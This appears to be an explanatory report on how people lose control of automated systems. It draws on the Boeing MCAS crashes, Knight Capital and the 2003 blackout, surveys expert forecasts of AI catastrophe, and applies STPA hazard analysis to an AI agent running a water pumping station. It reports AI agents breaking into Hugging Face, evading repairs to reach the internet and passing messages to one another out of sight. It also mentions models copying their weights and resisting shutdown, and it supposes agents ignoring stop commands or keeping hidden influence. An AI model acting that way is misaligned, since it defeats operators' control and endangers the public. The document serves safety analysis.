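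The pilots had almost no information that would have explained this. Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals and training. A message that the two sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air's did not have. The first officer spent most of the flight finding and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which was a symptom of the faulty sensor but not what was pushing the nose down.

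The pilots had a means of stopping MCAS that had worked the night before, but to use it they had to recognise an unfamiliar fault among several alarms while talking to air traffic control. KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate, but it also criticised the airline's maintenance, the incomplete report from the previous flight and the crew's coordination. The software was not the only cause, though the other failings would not have mattered in the same way if a single bad sensor could not have triggered MCAS.

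Boeing had reminded crews about the cut-out switches before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing everyone aboard. The pilots used the switches, but at high speed they could not move the stabiliser with the backup hand wheel. Electric power to the stabiliser came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. An override that works at one speed may be useless at another, and a test in calm conditions would not have revealed this. Boeing later changed MCAS to act only if both sensors agreed, and only once on a false reading.

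### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States, made unintended trades for about 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

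The software was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and could send them to exchanges without human approval. It handled at least about 1 percent of all trading in listed American shares. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the part that alerted Power Peg when an order was complete, and never tested Power Peg again. In 2012 Knight wrote new code that reused the old signal for starting Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

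When the market opened at 9:30, the signal started Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg kept sending orders without counting the shares already traded. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 a second.

Starting at 8:01, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that account collected trades from several sources. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The limit was also not linked to the router, so exceeding it did not stop any orders.

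Staff tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it worked properly. Those servers then started Power Peg too, and the losses grew. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures telling its technology staff when to disconnect a faulty system. Losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so disconnecting first and investigating afterwards would have been much cheaper, even if it had angered some customers.

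Knight had also missed a chance to learn from a smaller accident. In October 2011 one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not ask whether other systems could send bad orders. According to Hindustan Times, Stuart Russell warned in November 2026 that loss of control of AI agents could spread from cyberspace to financial markets. Knight's losses show that software unable to plan can already do serious damage in those markets.

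### The silent alarm behind the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and the Canadian province of Ontario lost power. Alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, was one of the main causes, though it had no control over the grid and was only meant to alert operators when a line disconnected or a reading went out of range. A joint US-Canadian task force reconstructed the afternoon's events in its final report (2004).

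The alarms stopped working at 14:14. The operators got no warning of this, and a crashed alarm program looks the same on screen as a grid without problems. The computer that hosted the alarms failed at 14:41, and the backup took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. These computer failures automatically paged the company's computer staff, who restarted the main machine and believed they had fixed it, but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again.

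Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. All three were carrying less than their rated load. Each failure pushed more current onto the remaining lines. Other companies phoned to report trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators had received no matching alarms and did not realise until about 15:42 that their own system was at fault. The regional coordinator, which should have provided a second check, also had an incomplete view of the grid. Its computer model had been giving bad results, and an analyst had switched off the automatic runs to repair it, then forgotten to switch them back on.

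At 16:05 a protective relay disconnected a fourth major line. Relays are simple devices that cut off a line automatically, because a person would be far too slow to prevent damage from a short circuit. The high current and low voltage that triggered this one resembled a distant short circuit but came from overload. The relay worked according to its settings, and the disconnection set off a cascade that was essentially over by 16:13.

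The task force concluded that operators could have averted the blackout by cutting at least 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed. They had the authority and equipment to do this, but their screens seemed normal, so they saw no reason to black out parts of two cities. No automated controller had gone rogue, and an engineer who considered only what the alarm software could do to the grid would have rated it harmless.

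### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are often poorly placed to step in when an automated system fails. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which usually means watching for failures and taking over when one occurs. But people cannot stay alert for long when almost nothing happens, so they need an automatic alarm, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. FirstEnergy's operators relied on such an alarm and did not notice when it failed.

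Taking over is also harder than doing the job all along. An operator who rarely runs the process by hand loses skill and has little feel for its present state. Yet the handover comes when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge also warned that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. On flight 610, the captain's corrections masked the problem in the same way. They kept the altitude fairly steady, so the first officer, busy with his checklist, had little sign of how hard the aircraft was to fly until he took over.

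One of Bainbridge's ironies is that the more reliable an automated system is, the less practice its operators get, and the more the company may have to spend on training them. A water utility that buys an agent to save on shift staff may therefore have to spend some of the savings on training. If the agent works for three years without a fault, the people who last ran the plant by hand may have retired.

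Automation can still be worthwhile despite these failures. Air travel has become much safer as cockpits have become more automated, although better engines, weather forecasts and training also helped. Investigators study the flights that crash, so their reports contain little about the many flights on which software prevented an error. The reports are useful for learning how automation fails, but a utility cannot use them to determine whether it would be safer without automation.

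### Tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both tightly coupled and interactively complex. A system is tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next and there is little slack to absorb a mistake. It is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Perrow reasoned that small failures in such a system will eventually combine faster than people can understand them.

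A waterworks has both loosely and tightly coupled parts. A reservoir holds hours of supply, so if an agent stops filling it, operators have time to think. Chlorine dosing is much more tightly coupled if treated water reaches the first houses within twenty minutes. Coupling can also change during an accident. At FirstEnergy, Knight and Lion Air, people had the most time to act when they had the least reason to think anything was wrong. FirstEnergy had 111 minutes between the loss of its alarms and the failure of the fourth line, after which the grid collapsed in about seven minutes. Knight had 89 minutes, during which emails went unread, and Lion Air had a whole night.

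Perrow's critics dispute that such accidents are inevitable. Researchers who study what they call high-reliability organisations point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which combine danger, complexity and speed but have few serious accidents. The inquiries also seem to support the critics, because they found cheap measures that would have helped, such as a second technician's check or properly trimmed trees. Perrow's defenders can answer that these measures look cheap only afterwards, when everyone knows which of the many possible checks mattered. This is a fair answer, but it is a reason to do more checks.

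A company can also accept Perrow's conclusion and plan for accidents. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies the theory to AI and argues that firms and countries prepared for recurring accidents could do better over time than those that only won the race to build the technology. Its scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. But Knight's case supports the general point. Its trouble began with one missed server and became a disaster because the firm could not stop trading.

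### From fixed programs to agents that plan

The programs in these accidents had no hidden aims and could not have deceived anyone. Authority to act, a bad input and slow or missing feedback were enough for people to lose control. MCAS followed a rule that started again after each correction, so it pushed the nose down each time the pilots raised it, which looked very much like a machine resisting control. An engineer who dismisses the risk of losing control because "the model doesn't want anything" would have dismissed the risk from MCAS for the same reason.

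Yet the same programs were easier to stop because they could not search for a way around a disconnection. When the crew of the Denpasar flight used the cut-out switches, MCAS had no other route to the stabiliser. Knight's router did harm only while it was connected. The OpenAI agents that later broke into Hugging Face, by contrast, found new ways to reach the internet within about a day of a repair. A former software developer writes in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that in his day, a program could get access to another system only if a person provided it. Engineers can therefore learn little from the older accidents about whether a disconnection will hold against software that looks for a way around it.

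Agents might also avoid some of the older failures, and that possible benefit should be weighed along with the dangers. A capable agent in the router's place might have read the emails and connected them to the trades, or noticed that the left and right sensors on an aircraft disagreed. Nobody has shown this in a working plant, and an agent that reasons from a bad reading may give a more convincing explanation for the wrong action.

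Investigating an agent will probably be harder. Boeing could replay flight 610's faults in an engineering simulator, because MCAS responds to the same inputs in the same way. CISA notes that engineers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same question can produce different answers. After an accident, an investigator might run an agent a hundred times without seeing it repeat the fatal command.

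An error could also spread further. Thapa and colleagues point out that utilities with no physical connection may depend on the same model, data or cloud service, so one fault could reach all of them. Older automation had a milder form of this problem, since every 737 MAX had the same MCAS and many utilities bought their control software from the same few suppliers. But the provider of a cloud-hosted model can change it for every plant overnight, which those suppliers usually could not do with their products.

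Google's cooling system is a good comparison for the agent at the water works if the engineer only lets it choose pump speeds from a fixed range, and separate controls check each choice. In that case, the three accidents cover much of what could go wrong. They show only some of the ways the agent could fail if it can also write code, use the internet or change its own permissions.

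## What expert panels, researchers and engineers expect

No plant yet has years of records on agents that can plan, write code and use the internet, so engineers often turn to expert opinion to predict how such agents will behave. Those opinions range from outright dismissal of the risk to an estimated 70 percent chance of human extinction within three years.

### Two panels, before the summer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for a severe loss of control, but not at levels that would enable one. Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the neural networks behind current AI, chaired the report. In one laboratory study, researchers presented files to a model as its own code and weights, and the model copied them to new servers. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. A severe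 loss of control would also require many such abilities to work together over long periods outside the laboratory.

The *2026 Singapore Consensus* reaches a similar conclusion. By 2026, researchers had studied models that copied themselves, resisted shutdown or improved the software around them. The Consensus treats these results as early evidence about "specific component capabilities", not as evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control. It expresses more concern about the near future, citing "credible fears" that some AI systems may soon spread through cyberspace like an invasive species.

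Both panels reached these judgements before the incidents of summer 2026 became public. The first report came out on 3 February, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The scientists behind the Consensus met in May and dated their report July. Its section on loss of control does not mention the break-in at Hugging Face that month. In September, The Korea Times still quoted the February report's judgement as a description of current systems.

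Some of the reasoning behind that conclusion about severe loss of control now looks dated. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that agents lost track of their progress on longer tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did much better at both. But there is no sign that they resisted shutdown, so the conclusion may still be right.

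The two verdicts are also less independent than they seem, so they should count for less than two separate warnings. Bengio sat on the steering committee for the Consensus, other contributors worked on both documents, and the Consensus cites the February report for its claim that current capabilities are insufficient.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before either panel gave its verdict.

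*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes the sample for a survey by AI Impacts. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (10 percent), of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

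The general question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10 percent.

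Another version of the question replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 10 percent for this version in the 2023 round, twice the median for the general question. Losing control is only one way AI advances might cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the wording probably caused the difference. The narrower question may have helped people picture a particular disaster, or some may have taken it to assume that control had already failed.

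Wording has an even larger effect on predicted dates. In the latest round, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they answered 2098 when asked when machines could automate every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a gap of more than 69 years between the answers to similar questions in the 2023 round.

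Critics suspect that people worried about AI are more likely to answer the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the 2023 invitation did not mention risk, and that 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it also weakens the figure, because many respondents said they had discussed the subject a few times at most.

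Selection can affect results far more in other groups. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered a slightly different version of the general question, and the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference from the researchers' 5 percent partly to who chose to attend.

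Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the probability estimates, since someone can give a disaster a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something more likely. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 83 percent thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals.

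Few surveys have appeared since the summer. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports one by the publication Cybernews, which questioned 103 AI researchers online in early October 2026. About 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. The sample is too small and too different from AI Impacts' sample to show whether the incidents changed researchers' minds.

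### Why experts disagree

Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different predictions about capability, propensity and environment, the three conditions for a severe loss of control. More information does not always resolve this disagreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. After long discussions, neither group moved much towards the other.

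The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found would be an independent evaluator discovering that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected even this to close only about 5 percent of the gap between them. Most of the disagreement seems to be about the more distant future, so tests of today's models cannot settle it.

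Researchers' expectations also vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth in capabilities. Company researchers may have better evidence because they see unreleased models, but they may also be biased towards expecting rapid progress because they work with people who have staked their careers on it.

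"AI risk" also covers many different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. Its 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10 percent for 18 of 24 risks. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 85 percent. The risks surely overlap, but the combined figure suggests that experts judge each risk in isolation and seldom check whether their estimates are plausible together.

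The experts spread their votes widely when asked which three risks concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent. Over-reliance and unsafe use, the category closest to the water works, came eighth, although specialists in that area had ranked it 20th of the 24 by severity. The severity scale was built for catastrophes, so a risk that ranks low on it can still be the one most likely to injure a utility's customers.

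### Engineers and operators

None of these studies was designed to sample the people who run power stations, water works or hospital equipment. The few surveys of these people tend to cover whether an organisation uses AI or fears cyberattacks, and seldom cover whether staff could stop an AI that was giving bad commands.

A utility can fill part of this gap by asking each shift supervisor, separately and before any group discussion, how soon their shift would notice a wrong dose and whether it could run the works by hand. Operators have experience with these questions, and the utility can check their answers with a drill.

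### Warnings by individuals

Most of the risk estimates that reach the public come from individuals. Many appeared within days of each other in September 2026, after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports his former colleague Evan Hubinger's estimate. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody knew how to estimate the risk, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher estimates.

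| Forecaster | Event | Chance | Period and conditions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI agents become able to take over the internet | "might"; no figure | 6 to 12 months, unless companies spend more time on safeguards | The Korea Times |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction | over 10% | Within a decade | Los Angeles Times |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills all humans | 10% | Within a decade | International Business Times Australia |
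| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Human extinction | about 50% | No period given | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction | 70% | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |

These forecasts cannot be averaged, because Amodei describes an ability that agents might acquire, while the others estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Williams's figure applies only if governments and companies do nothing, so it is not his estimate of what will happen. The periods also change when others report them. Hubinger spoke of the next decade, which runs to 2036, but in the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article, humanity is at risk "this decade", which ends several years sooner.

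Paul Christiano, who has worked for years on aligning AI with human intentions, gives no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) asked analysts about a scenario in which AI takes over vital infrastructure and kills people. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology feared that vague instructions might next time lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals instead of Hugging Face. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, said that existential risk received more media attention than its likelihood justified. Peter Slattery of MIT took the scenario seriously but was unsure how feasible it was for AI to keep improving itself.

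The forecast most directly relevant to plants comes from the consultancy Gartner, which predicted in February 2026 that a misconfigured AI would shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Gartner suggested how this might happen, for instance through a flawed update, but gave no probability and no data for calculating one. The prediction is still plausible, because it requires only an ordinary mistake by an AI with too much authority.

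### Commercial interests and track records

People on both sides of this debate have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI models, so when they warn that their products may soon be powerful enough to take over the internet, they are also making a claim about how good those products are. They might also find strict rules easier to meet than smaller rivals would. Gartner sells advice to the organisations it warns. Jensen Huang, who rejects talk of catastrophe and has complained that it does a lot of damage, runs Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed.

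These interests are a reason to ask for evidence, but they do not show that anyone is wrong or insincere. Coxon had already given up his job when he issued his warning, and he denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. Amodei called for the industry to slow down, which could reduce Anthropic's sales.

The lack of a track record is harder to overcome. Weather forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, and after hundreds of forecasts anyone can check whether it rained about 30 percent of the times they gave a 30 percent chance. Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction this way. Amodei's warning can be partly checked, because its period ends in September 2027. But even if no agents have taken over the internet by then, he could reasonably say that they had become able to, or that companies had heeded his warning.

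AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think its respondents' forecasts are highly reliable, but argues that they are useful because they disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried. The evidence supports this modest use. Many informed people consider a catastrophe plausible enough to deserve study, although their estimates of its probability differ by more than a factor of 100.

### One pumping station

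The engineer at the water works cannot use Hubinger's estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, or about 1 percent a year, to work out how likely her agent is to overdose the chlorine next year, even if she accepts it. The estimate covers every route to extinction, including engineered viruses, and depends mostly on models that do not yet exist. Her choice of valve controls would make little difference if extinction occurred, but a drifting sensor could mislead the agent just as easily even if the chance of extinction were zero.

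Estimates of global catastrophe don't measure the risk that a particular water station or hospital faces from using an AI agent. Two stations can use the same model in the same year and face very different risks. One might have a person enter the pumping schedule the agent suggests, while the other lets the agent set the chlorine dose directly and change its own alarm limits.

Gartner's forecast is no easier to apply, even though it concerns infrastructure. The United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems. If the predicted shutdown hit one of them, the average chance per system would be one in 50,000, but almost all of the risk would fall on the systems that had given an AI direct authority over their equipment.

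The engineer can use the warnings better if she ignores the percentages and treats the events as scenarios. For Amodei's scenario, she could ask whether the waterworks could supply water for a week without an internet connection. A storm or a fault at the cloud provider could cut the connection just as a swarm of agents could, so she needs the answer whether or not she believes his warning.

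## Finding the ways a particular system can go wrong

An engineer who wants to know how her agent could cause harm has to start with the equipment it will run. She can do this early in the design, using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats accidents as failures of control. In their view, a system is safe as long as something keeps it within certain limits, and it can leave those limits even when every part works as intended.

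The engineer first names the losses she wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. She then diagrams who commands whom and who reports to whom, lists the commands that could create a hazard, and asks how each could come about, all without needing to estimate probabilities.

### A pumping station

Suppose the water utility is planning a station where two pumps push treated water through a valve into a storage tank 5 metres deep. The water then runs downhill to a town with a small hospital. Operators try to keep the level between 2 and 4.5 metres. At night, when the town uses little water, the level rises 5 centimetres a minute with both pumps on, so a tank at 4.5 metres overflows in ten minutes. An AI agent will set the pumping schedule to keep electricity costs low. It will also be able to start and stop the pumps and open and close the valve without anyone approving each command.

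Leveson and Thomas define a loss as anything the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. The utility decides that its losses are death or injury, an interruption of the town's supply, and damage to equipment or nearby property. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to one of these losses if conditions around it are unfavourable. The distinction keeps the team working on things it can change. The designers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, but they can try to prevent a release of radioactive material that the wind could spread.

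| Hazard | Conditions that would make it harmful | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| The tank overflows | Water runs onto a road on a freezing night | Injury, damage |
| The tank falls below 1 metre | The hospital or a fire crew needs water | Interruption, injury |
| Pressure in the pipe exceeds its rating | Somebody is standing nearby when it bursts | Injury, damage |
| A pump or valve moves during maintenance | A technician has a hand inside | Injury |
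| Equipment acts on commands that operators can't stop or correct in time | The commands are wrong | Any of the three |

Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than seven to ten hazards, and Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* gives only two for a chemical reactor, which are that toxic chemicals escape or that the plant can't make its product. Leveson and Thomas also warn against listing causes as hazards. A team that writes down "level sensor fails" will look for a better sensor, and may not notice that the tank can overflow even if the sensor works perfectly. "Agent ignores stop command", which the engineer added to her list after working through the arguments about machine goals, is also a cause. It leads to the hazard in the last row, which is the form loss of control would take at this station.

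The team can turn each hazard into a requirement by stating what must happen to prevent it. For example, the water must stay below 5 metres, and if it passes, say, 4.8 metres, the inflow must stop within four minutes, because the last 20 centimetres take that long to fill. At this stage the requirement should not specify how the station will meet it, so that the team doesn't settle on the first device that comes to mind.

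### Who commands and who reports

The next step is to draw the station as a set of control loops, in which commands go down and information comes back up. A table can hold the same content.

| Controller | Commands | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Operations manager | Sets the rules for each shift and approves the agent's permissions | Monthly reports |
| Operator on shift | Sets the agent's targets; can overrule or disconnect it | Tank level, pump status, the agent's schedule |
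| AI agent | Sets the schedule; sends start, stop, open and close commands | Tank level, pipe pressure, valve position, electricity prices |
| Local controller | Switches the pump motors and drives the valve | Signals from the sensors |

Drawing this up often shows what is missing. Here the operator sees neither the agent's individual commands nor the position of the valve. If the agent closed the valve while a pump was running, he might notice only when the tank stopped filling. The agent also receives no information about maintenance, so it could start a pump while a technician was working on it, even with no fault in any part of the station.

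The agent is part of two control loops, one in which it controls the pumps and one in which the operator controls it. The engineer therefore has to examine both the operator's commands to the agent and the agent's commands to the pumps.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Few commands are dangerous in themselves. Closing the valve is routine when the pumps are off but may burst the pipe when they are on. STPA analysts therefore examine each command under four headings, looking for circumstances in which it would create a hazard.

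| Kind of unsafe control action | Example at the station | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The command doesn't come | The agent fails to start a pump when the tank is down to 1.2 metres and the town is drawing water | The tank falls too low |
| The command comes when it shouldn't | The agent closes the valve while a pump is running | Excess pressure |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent stops the pumps five minutes after the tank is full | Overflow |
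| The command lasts too long or ends too soon | The valve needs the "open" command for 60 seconds; the agent holds it for 20, then starts a pump | Excess pressure |

The agent has five commands (start, stop, open, close and set the schedule), which makes 20 boxes. Some will be empty, since a command that takes effect instantly can't last too long. An engineer and an experienced operator could probably fill in the rest in an afternoon.

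### Tracing one late command

The last step is to ask how each unsafe control action could happen. For example, how could the agent end up stopping the pumps five minutes after the tank is full?

The problem may be in the feedback. If the level reading takes 15 minutes to reach the agent, the tank will have been overflowing for five minutes by the time the agent sees 4.5 metres. A sensor that reads 0.6 metres too low would be worse. The water spills over at 5 metres, when the display would show 4.4, so the agent would never see the 4.5 it was waiting for. The pumps would run until the schedule ended or somebody noticed the water outside.

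The agent may also have accurate readings and reason badly from them. Suppose electricity is cheap until six in the morning, and the agent expects the town to start drawing water at ten to six, so it lets the pumps run past 4.5 metres. But the day is a public holiday, and the town is still asleep. The agent might also take the operator's instruction to "hold the pumps" as an order to keep them running. It might give the cost target more weight than the level limit because only the cost has a score, or decide that it is in a test with no real water. The engineer could read and check every rule in a conventional control program. A language model's rules and beliefs aren't written down anywhere, so she can list mistakes it might make but can't tell when the list is complete.

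Finally, the agent may send the stop command in time, but the equipment may not carry it out. The pump motor's electrical switch may have welded itself shut. A network fault may drop the command while the agent's log shows it as sent. The pumps may also stop and then restart because the local controller still holds a schedule that the agent loaded the evening before. The command itself was safe in all these cases, but Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to look for them anyway, since a correct command that has no effect can also lead to a loss.

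These causes need different repairs. For example, a second sensor would not solve the problem of the public holiday, and clearer instructions would not free a welded switch. The requirement to stop the inflow within four minutes, whatever the agent commands, protects against more of these causes than any single repair, provided that the device that stops the inflow doesn't rely on the same faulty level sensor or welded switch.

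### Two studies of AI and loss of control

Two recent studies apply STPA to loss of control of AI systems. Neither concerns a physical plant. They share an author, Sean Fillingham, so their agreement on the method's value is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of ways people could lose control of AI. The causes are sorted by where they arise in the control loop: in the rules people follow, in what people believe about the AI, in the AI's own behaviour, or in the channels that carry commands and information. The researchers tried out the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb threats, while people check samples of what it flags and what it ignores. In one scenario, somebody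 makes a minor repair by adding a keyword to the agent's instructions, and the agent's overall accuracy falls because the new word interacts unpredictably with what the model has already learned.

They found the table straightforward to use, and many of its rows fitted the case. This is mild evidence, since they tested their own table on their own example and didn't compare it with any other method. They also left out systems in which an AI is the automatic controller, so at the pumping station the table covers the operator's control of the agent but not the agent's control of the pumps. It still includes a cause that an engineer might overlook: people may fail to take an AI offline, even when they know they should, because they have come to depend on it.

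*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines a coding agent inside a typical AI company, reconstructed from public documents. The researchers modelled three controllers (a safety team, a software engineer and the agent) and seven kinds of command. A language model then proposed about 250 ways these commands could go wrong, and another copy of the model sorted them into 35 general patterns. In several of these patterns, no component fails. For example, the safety team may recognise the danger but shut the agent down too late because a procedure requires several approvals or a warning is sitting in a queue.

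They cite OpenAI's description of its own monitoring, in which a review of a coding agent's work comes about 30 minutes after the event. That may be soon enough to catch a mistake in an unreleased program. At the pumping station, a review that began when the level passed 4.5 metres would finish 20 minutes after the tank started to overflow.

Carlucci and colleagues also analyse the command to shut an agent down under the same four headings as any other command, which reveals an easily missed problem at the station. If the operator disconnects the agent while both pumps are running, nothing may be left to stop them. With the tank at 4 metres, he has 20 minutes to take over. He could also disconnect the agent too late or, as in the chat-monitoring example, reconnect it because he wrongly believes it has been fixed. Disconnecting the agent may not end its influence, because programs it started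 can keep running and a revoked login may still work for a time.

The study shows that the method can generate plausible dangers for an AI agent, but not which of them happen. Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a company's records and chose not to rank what they found. They accept that other analysts would have drawn the system differently, and that the language model may have skewed the selection. A utility can learn more by comparing each scenario with its own logs and asking its staff.

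### Commands that nobody drew

The 20 boxes cover everything the agent can do only if its five commands are a complete list. Suppose the integrator also lets the agent write and run small programs to calculate better schedules. The engineer can add "run a program" to the table, but each program is a different command, and its consequences depend on what it can access. One program might rescale the level readings in the database. Another might restart the computer that feeds the operator's screen, or set a timer that starts a pump days later.

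Carlucci and colleagues faced the same difficulty. One row of their table classes the agent's commands to the computer's operating system as unsafe if they exceed the scope of the task. This is correct but gives a designer little idea of what to prevent. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had left messages for one another on a service meant for supplying software packages. An analyst diagramming that system beforehand would probably have shown the service as a source of packages, with no line between the agents.

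People can also do things that the design doesn't show, such as wedging a valve open with a piece of wood, and STPA analysts have always included people in their diagrams. But a shift operator has few reasons to look for such workarounds and little time to try them. An AI agent that can run programs might try hundreds in a night, especially if it can't reach its target by permitted means.

The method still helps, because the list of hazards doesn't grow with the list of commands. The agent can overflow this tank only if a pump runs, so the engineer can work backwards from the pump motor and find every device and account that can switch it on. If there are three, she has three routes to examine, whatever program the agent might write to use them. She can't trace the hazard of commands that operators can't stop in the same way, because an agent with broad software access might keep its influence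 through an account or a timer that nobody knows about. For that hazard, she has to either accept that her analysis is incomplete or reduce the agent's access until she can list its commands again. Thapa and colleagues call a design with this kind of reduced access a "bounded deployment", with limits on what the AI may do, what it connects to and how far the harm could spread.

### Comparison with a search for broken parts

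Most plants already use an older method called failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). The analyst lists every component and works out how each could fail and what would happen next. At the station, the analyst would find the inaccurate sensor, the welded switch and the broken network link, but would probably miss the public holiday and the misunderstood order to "hold the pumps", because no component failed in either case.

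Leveson and Thomas give an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A car rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved while the engine was off. When a ferry sailed, its motion triggered the devices in the rental cars on board, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived. The cars, the devices and the ferries all worked as designed. A similar flaw caused the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Engineers knew that its landing legs would produce a false signal as they unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements. The software treated the signal as a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

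Dividing a system into parts or functions also makes it hard to notice when one is missing. Thomas (2024) makes this point about aircraft in *STPA Introduction*, and it applies to the technician at the pumping station. A list of the station's components can't include the link that should have told the agent about maintenance, because that link doesn't exist.

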